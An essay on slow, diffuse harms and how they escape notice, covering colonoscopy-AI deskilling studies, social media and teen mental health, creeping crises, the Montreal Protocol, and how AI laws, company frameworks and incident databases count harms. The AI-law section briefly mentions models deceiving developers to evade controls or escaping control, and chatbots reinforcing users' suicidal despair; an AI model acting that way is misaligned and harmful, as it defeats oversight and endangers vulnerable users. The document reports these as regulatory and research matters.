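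Comparing people before and after a technology arrives avoids this problem, but only if someone took measurements before it arrived. In 1995 Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock shrinks by 30% in each of three generations, about two-thirds of the fish disappear, but no generation sees a loss of more than 30%.

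Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found evidence of this in 2005 when they interviewed 108 fishers around the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Memories can exaggerate the past, but photographs show similar losses elsewhere. Loren McClenachan used pictures of trophy catches from Key West, Florida, to estimate that the average fish in them weighed about 20 kilograms in 1956 and 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

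Shifting baselines also affected the debate over lead. By the 1960s, doctors had a figure for the normal amount of lead in blood, based on people who were exposed to leaded petrol, lead paint and other sources. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that this amount was typical but about 100 times the natural level. Anyone who used the typical level as the baseline would have counted most of the contamination as normal.

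### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medical AI has already led to a dispute over which baseline to use. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. If doctors come to depend on it, they may find fewer adenomas when it is off.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was installed with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648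 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and other things had also changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. His comments appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

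Budzyń and colleagues had acknowledged that the extra colonoscopies might have affected the result. They attributed the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as would happen if luck had pushed up some of those starting rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

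In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that doctors' behavior had changed but disputed that the change was necessarily harmful. They described a possible "skill reallocation," in which doctors who rely on software to spot growths give more of their attention to inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They also recommended regular practice with the AI turned off. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

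Later studies have not confirmed the fall. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analyzed 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms and found no decline in unaided detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors showed no significant loss either.

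The Norwegian trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it could have missed a smaller one. By a simple calculation, the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. The researchers planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each of the two experience groups, which they wrote was enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The sample-size formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so 688 per group is enough only if the two groups are combined.

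The Norwegian and Polish results could also both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had grown used to its help. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to overlook.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after medical AI use only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Lenharo that more studies would be needed to confirm the effect (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

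If the fall in unaided detection at the Polish clinics was real, it would also distort tests of how well the AI works. After the software arrived, doctors there found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, an apparent gain of about 3 points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had the software. A trial that began after it arrived could therefore report a benefit even if detection was no better than before.

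*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing whole American veterans' facilities, some of which were randomly selected to receive the software. Detection rose by 4 points at the facilities that had it and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The software therefore seems to help while it is on. The result doesn't show how those doctors would perform without it, and nobody could repeat the comparison once every hospital had the software.

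### Social media and adolescent mental health

Researchers who study social media face all of these difficulties. In a US government survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed much of the rise in teenage mental illness on smartphones and social media. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. She added that teenagers with mental health problems may use social media more or differently, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm.

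The best-known evidence for a tiny effect is Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's 2019 analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association. Haidt, Jean Twenge and others objected that the analysis had combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls' social media use, they found a considerably stronger association.

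All of these results are correlations, and better categories don't show the direction of causation. Facebook allowed a better test because it opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with surveys of students' health. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations compared with colleges that didn't have it yet. Because the study compared colleges rather than users, its estimate includes any effect on students who never joined.

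That is fairly strong evidence that early Facebook harmed college students, but weaker evidence about 13-year-olds today, who watch an endless feed of videos on a phone.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. In an experiment during the 2020 US election campaign, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, compared with people who left for only one week. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed almost 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, more symptoms of depression tended to follow a year later. But in January 2026, researchers at the University of Manchester reported that heavier use did not predict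 more symptoms a year later among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. Suppose social media worsened every teenager's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, as Facebook seems to have done for adults. If 10% would otherwise have passed some threshold for depression, about 11.1% now would. That is about 270,000 more of the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. No parent or teacher could notice such a change, and it would explain only a small part of a rise in depression from 8% to 20%.

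Haidt's side can reply that a few weeks away from a platform is a poor test of growing up with it, especially if everyone else stays on. The skeptics can point out that the share of teenagers with depression in the government survey fell to about 15% by 2024, although social media use remained almost universal. But recovery from the pandemic may explain that fall. The evidence makes some average harm plausible but doesn't establish that social media caused most of the earlier rise.

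Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s will not settle the question easily either. It took effect nationwide on December 10, 2025, so researchers have no Australian region without the ban to use as a comparison. They can compare Australia with other countries, or teenagers just under 16 with those just over. But many teenagers have friends on the other side of the age limit, so the ban may also affect those it doesn't cover.

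### An answer for a population but not for a person

To tell whether a technology caused a harm, we need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. For a population, researchers can estimate this from a similar group without the technology. In the APPROVe trial, there were 26 events among patients on placebo and 46 among those on rofecoxib, so about 20 of the 46 were extra. But no test could identify which 20 patients would otherwise have stayed well, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other.

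If the rate of an outcome among users is *R* times the rate among similar non-users, the extra cases make up this share of all cases among users:

extra share = (*R* − 1) / *R*

The share of cases caused by the product is 98% for the rare disease that became fifty times as common, so almost any patient can reasonably blame the product. The share is about 43% for rofecoxib in APPROVe and 17% for the common disease that rose by 20%. Civil courts often ask whether a product more likely than not caused an injury. If they relied on this share alone, all 120 people with the common disease would lose their cases, although the product had harmed 20 of them.

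The share is also an imperfect guide to one person's chances. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that an exposure can bring forward an illness that would have happened later anyway. Such an exposure harms people without adding to the final number of cases. A product can also harm some users while protecting others, and comparing totals shows only the net effect.

Sometimes one person's history is enough to link a harm to its cause. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes how the physician Leslie Florence noticed that patients who had taken thalidomide for months developed tingling feet and hands, and that their symptoms eased when they stopped. Comparing a person's symptoms before and after stopping works only if the harm is reversible and few other things change at the same time.

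At the earlier detection rate, doctors in the Polish clinics would have found adenomas in about 184 patients after the software arrived, instead of 145. If AI caused the fall, they missed adenomas in about 39 of the 503 patients who were told they had none. Those patients had no reason to complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about discrimination by automated systems, noting that people may not know whether their treatment was wrong until someone compares it with other people's. Sequential tests can look for patterns in individual reports as they arrive, but neither those tests nor AI incident databases can count a harm that no one knows to report.

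## Why known slow harms get less attention and later action

People may detect a slow harm without acting on it. In the early 1980s AIDS was killing many Americans, but politicians rarely spoke of it. President Reagan's administration began to treat the disease as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) gives this as an example of a "creeping crisis".

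### Creeping crises

They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that has four further features. Antibiotic resistance, another of their examples, has all four:

- The threat evolves over time and space. Resistance has built up over decades, as doctors in rich countries prescribed antibiotics too freely and struggling health systems in poorer ones used them as a cure-all.
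- Precursor events foreshadow it. Hospitals have outbreaks of "superbugs", but each can look like a separate local problem.
- Attention to it varies. Specialists may worry for years while voters and ministers do not, and public interest can rise after an outbreak and then fade.
- Authorities do too little about it. A hospital can stop its own outbreak without affecting how doctors elsewhere prescribe. Success against a symptom can even draw attention away from the underlying threat.

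A society can also recognize a creeping crisis and choose to live with it, because many people depend on what causes it. Boin and colleagues give cheap antibiotics, cars and the mass collection of personal data as examples. They also quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's remark "no solution, no problem", by which he meant that people are slow to treat something as a problem if nobody knows how to fix it.

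The definition of a creeping crisis includes a poor response, so a slow threat that governments handled well would not count as one. The definition therefore can't be used as evidence that governments handle slow threats badly. Boin and colleagues doubted that the nature of a problem has much effect on how much attention it gets, since people worry about UFOs and ignore well-documented dangers. If they are right, slowness alone can't explain why slow harms are neglected.

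### Focusing events

A sudden disaster can change the politics of an issue within days. The political scientist Thomas Birkland called such a disaster a potential focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a possible harm, and affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Slow harms usually build gradually, and they are often spread across many places or groups and discovered by different people at different times.

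In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

The National Research Council estimated in 2002 that less visible sources, such as road runoff, polluted rivers, small boats and aircraft, together put about 25 million gallons of oil a year into North American waters, more than twice the amount spilled by the *Exxon Valdez*. A concentrated spill does more damage to a coast than the same amount of oil spread thinly, so comparing volumes alone overstates the relative harm from these sources. Still, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 mainly addressed spills from ships and oil facilities, not oil washing off roads.

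Birkland and three colleagues later measured how disease outbreaks affected political attention. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, counted how often emerging diseases came up in the official record of Congress in each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared this with the number of cases worldwide. An increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases went with roughly twice as many mentions. An increase of only eight human cases of bird flu went with about 37% more. (The article gives these increases as 70% and 32%, but it reads the model's coefficients as percentages when they are logarithms. A coefficient of 0.706 means multiplying by *e*^0.706, or about 2.)

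Attention was therefore far from proportional to the number of people who fell ill. Bird flu also shows that gradually worsening statistics can prompt action before a disaster. It never infected more than 120 people a year, but it led American policymakers to revise their health emergency plans and vaccine liability rules. However, they feared a sudden pandemic, so this is weaker evidence that they would respond to a harm that stays slow.

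Attention doesn't guarantee prevention either. Congress passed 11 laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They mostly funded relief, testing and treatment, and DeLeo and colleagues found that none reformed institutions to prevent another pandemic. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups use them to promote their own explanations and solutions.

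### How societies amplify or weaken a warning

Most people hear about hazards from others. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how a warning can become stronger or weaker as it spreads. The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak or a scientific report. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends then act as "stations" that pass on the news. Each notices only part of the information, draws conclusions about the danger and judges how much it matters, often after talking to other people. They then decide whether to accept the risk, ignore it or do something about it.

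Their response can have further effects that spread beyond the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first expected to benefit. But worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%.

An event causes more alarm if people see it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider concern, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor may make them think that nobody is in control. News of a slow harm can have this effect too. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of the report that chlorofluorocarbons were depleting the ozone layer.

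The same stations can also weaken a warning, an effect called attenuation. The 1988 examples included smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in homes. Attenuation can begin with the experts. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also used in leaded petrol, and concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about chemicals in them. The agency knew that petrol emissions were a significant source of exposure, but journalists and politicians heard only about contaminated food and water.

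Researchers have mostly studied amplification, although Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, consider attenuation just as common. Attenuation is also harder to study, because a muted response leaves fewer articles to collect than a scare does. One study that Kasperson and colleagues describe found that the American public reacted little to growing signs of harm from opioid painkillers before 2011, which allowed the crisis to expand. But the researchers could not use the framework to determine how strong the response should have been, and critics say it can only explain events afterward. Without an independent measure of the danger, anyone can call a response they think too weak "attenuation".

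Counts of news articles at least show where attention went. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analyzed 271,854 American articles about risk from 2000 to 2021. The environment was among the least covered subjects and had more than 1,000 articles in only one of those years. Its three major bursts of coverage were about Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2017 hurricane season. The withdrawal of Vioxx also brought a burst of health coverage.

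One big story can also displace another. Coverage of the opioid crisis declined when COVID-19 arrived, even though American deaths from opioid overdoses rose from about 50,000 in 2019 to 69,000 in 2020. But the 14 major bursts of coverage that Bryce and colleagues identified made up only about 3% of the articles, so journalists also write about risk when there is no disaster.

### Who gains from delay

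Some people follow a slow harm closely because they would have to pay to prevent it. Suppose a rule would cost five manufacturers $20 million each now and prevent $400 million of harm in 30 years, spread evenly over 100 million people. Each manufacturer has good reason to hire lobbyists, while a member of the public, who would gain only $4, has little reason even to write a letter.

The delay also makes the rule look less worthwhile, because economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. If they discount by 3% a year, the $400 million is worth about $165 million today, well above the rule's total cost of $100 million. At 5% it is worth about $93 million, which is less than the rule costs.

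Uncertainty can also help opponents of control. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an argument about fisheries by Donald Ludwig and two colleagues. When nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can withstand, they argued, political pressure favors the optimistic estimates, so regulators allow too much fishing even under laws meant to prevent it.

Responsibility for a slow harm is also often split. Doctors, farmers, drug companies and several ministries could all help reduce antibiotic resistance, but none could solve it alone, and each can blame the others. Officials may also hesitate to act on an old problem because acting draws attention to their earlier neglect.

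Sudden hazards create some of the same incentives. Tanker owners had reasons to oppose costly safety rules before 1989, just as the makers of leaded petrol did in the 1920s. But after the *Exxon Valdez* spill that year, millions of people cared about the same problem at once, which made it harder for a small group to block a law.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Late knowledge can also delay action, as David Collingridge warned. When a technology is young, people don't know enough about it to justify controls, partly because its uses are still changing. By the time they do, so many people depend on it that it is hard to control.

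Leaded petrol fits only the second half of this account. Experts had described the danger before the fuel was in general use, but their knowledge was not enough without someone willing to act on it.

Parson argued that history refutes the strongest version of the dilemma, in which effective control is impossible. Engineers could not calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but they added several layers of protection anyway. There were few plants, competent organizations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. In the early 1970s biologists paused some of the first genetic engineering experiments while they assessed the risks.

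Parson's examples of strict control despite poor knowledge all involved a possible catastrophe. Regulators require backup cooling systems at nuclear plants without waiting for a meltdown. But a company whose product may cause slow harm can often keep selling it while scientists gather evidence, unless the law requires proof of safety first, as it does for medicines. The dilemma is probably worse for slow harms because people are less willing to accept costly precautions against them while the evidence is uncertain.

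### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes acted firmly on a slow harm. In 1987, they signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to restrict chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 13 years after scientists first published the warning. The treaty originally cut use of chlorofluorocarbons by half. In 1990, governments strengthened it to a ban, taking effect by 2000 in industrialized countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to earth.fm. It now covers 197 countries, including every country that ever produced significant amounts of the chemicals (Jehn, 2026). Production fell by 98% over the following decades, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*.

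Popular accounts give much of the credit to the ozone "hole" over Antarctica. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a world "struck with fear" when scientists announced it in 1985. The thinning had developed over several years, but its discovery was much like a focusing event. The hole was easy to picture and had a specific location, and officials and the public learned of it at about the same time. British scientists could recognize the change because they had been measuring ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, whereas American health officials had no such baseline for lead in people's bodies.

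But the hole can't explain the earliest steps. The United States and several other countries banned chlorofluorocarbons in most spray cans in the late 1970s. Governments agreed on a first, general treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the British team published its findings. When negotiators met in Montreal, scientists had not yet confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that the talks had relied on models of gradual global depletion, not on the hole. The hole probably did more to bring about the 1990 ban, because researchers had confirmed its cause by then.

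Substitutes also helped, but not all of them were ready in advance. Manufacturers could easily replace chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans with other gases or a simple pump. Replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have replacements ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The treaty helped create that market, so the availability of substitutes was partly a result of regulation as well as a cause of it.

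Some of these substitutes created another slow harm. Hydrofluorocarbons do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives*, by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, considers how the treaty's institutions could manage that second transition.

A few companies made most chlorofluorocarbons, so governments had relatively few factories to monitor. But a small industry can also organize opposition easily, as the makers of leaded petrol did. How much the companies stood to lose probably mattered more than their number. Chlorofluorocarbons brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the replacements, whereas the Ethyl Corporation's business depended on its lead additive.

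The expected benefits were also unusually large. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected more than $1 trillion in benefits even if the United States acted alone. These estimates covered many decades and depended heavily on the value the agency placed on each life, but they gave the United States, the largest economy, a reason to act without waiting for other countries.

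Other countries still had to join. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes how the treaty combined binding commitments and regular reporting with incentives and penalties. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and poorer members got more time and financial help.

The ozone case is strong evidence against the idea that people act on a slow harm only after it produces a disaster. It also weakens the stricter form of Collingridge's dilemma, since chlorofluorocarbons were already part of everyday life when scientists discovered the danger. The explanation based on incentives fits the case better, because the main producer could afford to adapt and the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone. But these conditions coincided with each other and with the striking image of the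 ozone hole, so we can't tell from one treaty how much each contributed.

Few slow harms have all these advantages. GESDA suggests that the treaty's lessons may apply most directly to PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Jehn thinks they are harder to apply to climate change. In one respect, they seem even harder to apply to antibiotic resistance, because millions of people contribute to it by using drugs that often have no good substitute.

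## Which harms AI laws, company frameworks and incident databases count

Lists of AI harms differ in what they require. Some only describe risks for researchers and officials to discuss. Others set out what a company must test before it releases a model, or report after something goes wrong. If slow harms appear only on the descriptive lists, people have foreseen those harms but haven't required anyone to act on them.

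### Broad inventories

Researchers at MIT have combined 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in their AI Risk Repository, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Of the repository's 24 types of risk, six are socioeconomic or environmental, such as rising inequality and the concentration of power. Another three clearly include slow harms: damage to the information people share, overreliance on AI, and loss of human autonomy. Together, these nine make up 38% of the types, but the count is rough because most types mix slow and fast harms. Overreliance, for example, includes a driver who trusts the autopilot and crashes.

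The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of over 30 countries, includes a smaller share of societal risks than the 2025 edition. Two of the eight risks it examines are "systemic", namely effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition classed six of 13 as systemic, including harm to the environment and to privacy.

Experts don't seem to regard the slow types as minor. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey in which 272 specialists gave 18 of the repository's 24 types more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. At least three of the nine types counted above must be among those 18, because only 15 types fall outside the nine.

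Government documents discuss some slow harms much less than others. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, proposals and standards. The three least covered types of risk were the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", AI welfare, and risks from interacting AI systems. Security weaknesses and lack of transparency were among the most covered. "Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misunderstood that category.

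This mapping measures how much documents discuss a risk, not what they require companies to do about it. Several clear and specific sentences about a risk were enough for a document to get the highest score, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). Most of the documents came from the US federal government, and many were only proposals. To find out what companies must do about a harm, we have to look at individual laws.

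### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It centers on "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

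- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot helped one user make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, that would meet the definition. If a chatbot instead worsened the despair of many lonely users, and 60 more of them died by suicide over a year than would have otherwise, the toll would be the same, but the deaths would be separate events. A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty chatbot was the single incident, but agreeing with a user's despair would still not be one of the three listed acts.

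Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments whenever they release a new model. They can cover slow harms in these documents, but the law does not require it. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency agency within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

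The law leaves out some acute dangers too. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that had already caused harm. The theft of a model is therefore not reportable under the theft provision unless it has led to an injury.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Amendments in March 2026 gave the act the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), so the two main state laws on frontier AI share the "single incident" test. The RAISE Act takes effect on January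 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

California has dealt with one diffuse harm in a separate law. SB 243, from October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count covers all of an operator's users, and reporting doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths. The omission of lonely users from SB 53 thus partly reflects California's use of separate laws for different harms, although SB 243 covers only one kind of product and a few of its effects.

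### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which can include harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

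Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. An appendix to the code lists much broader categories, with examples such as public mental health, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. Companies must consider these too, but they need to fully assess only those they identify as systemic risks of their own model.

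A company could therefore consider whether its chatbot makes people emotionally dependent, decide that the effect is not systemic, and go no further. The code's criteria for that decision include whether a risk could materialize quickly, which counts against slow harms. But they also include wide reach, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal, and many slow harms have all three.

The Act's incident-reporting rules focus more on events. Providers must report serious incidents, such as those that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) objected that the definition omits many harms that most people would call serious. They also noted that reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. A harm that appears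 as a few cases in each country would be hard to notice without combined reports.

### Company frameworks

The leading AI companies also have safety frameworks of their own. These name the capabilities a company considers most dangerous and the safeguards it promises to have in place once a model reaches a certain threshold. The versions that three of them published in 2025 had much in common:

| Company | Date | Capabilities with thresholds |
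|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation |

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also included persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The company removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

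OpenAI's new framework tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow harm isn't instantaneous, so it could qualify only if nobody could undo it. The requirement to be measurable would also be hard to meet, since investigators often can't separate a slow harm from the background rate.

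Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions. The two companies made opposite choices about similar risks, so the nature of the harm did not determine whether a company covered it. However, experiments can test whether a model manipulates people. None of the three companies had a threshold for people gradually losing skills or for effects on jobs.

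Inventories of AI harms include slow harms, but the duties set by laws and company frameworks mostly leave them out. The main exceptions are manipulation, which is on the European code's mandatory list and in Google DeepMind's framework, and the harms covered by narrower laws such as SB 243.

### Incident databases

Evidence from everyday use could show that a list of harms has left out something important. Much of the public evidence about AI comes from incident databases, which volunteers, researchers and officials compile mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. In AIAAIC, another large database, the event must be "sudden".

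Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analyzed 499 incidents from these two databases. They warned that harms that "accumulate over time" are "unlikely to surface" because both databases define an incident as a single event. For example, only three of the 499 incidents involved the resources needed to build and run AI.

This gap may have affected one of Li and colleagues' main findings, that generative AI mostly harms people who did not use it. Malicious use, such as deepfakes, was the most common cause in their data, with 198 cases. But they noted that isolation and weaker critical thinking could mainly affect users. If the databases recorded those harms, users might make up a larger share of the people harmed.

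Some slow harms enter the databases once they produce an event. Li and colleagues had to add a new category, "overburdening ecosystems", for cases in which AI-generated material overwhelmed places meant for human work. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission forms. The extra work for editors had built up story by story, as it did for arXiv's moderators, but the closures gave reporters a specific event to report.

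*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, includes the case of a 14-year-old who formed an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues classified the harm as loss of life and noted that no single message needed to cross a safety threshold for the conversations to end in harm. If he had instead become withdrawn and stopped seeing his friends, there would probably have been no news report and no incident entry.

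In 2022 the editors of the AI Incident Database proposed a separate class, called "issues", for reports that did not meet the definition of an incident (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). An issue is a harm that people expect or suspect from an AI system but that has not yet happened or come to light. The editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian. They could include the checkpoint system as an issue without such a case.

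The class was for warnings, not for slow harms in general. It suits a slow harm that nobody has detected yet, but a harm that researchers have already measured across a population, without a triggering event, fits neither definition neatly. The same editors introduced "variants", which are repeated incidents with the same system, the same causes and similar harms, so that they could record thousands of similar failures without investigating each one.

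In practice the editors interpret "event" broadly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explained in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that they accept harms to society, though these are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare. In one entry, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

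Another entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm has no obvious end either, since some families lost their children to foster care. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as thousands, so the total number of AI incidents is a poor measure of how much harm there was.

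Mengesha and colleagues gave a sense of how much the databases miss. They searched the OECD's incident database for Americans who had harmed themselves after conversations with chatbots. After removing duplicates and general articles, they had one case from 2024 and three from 2025. They estimated that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

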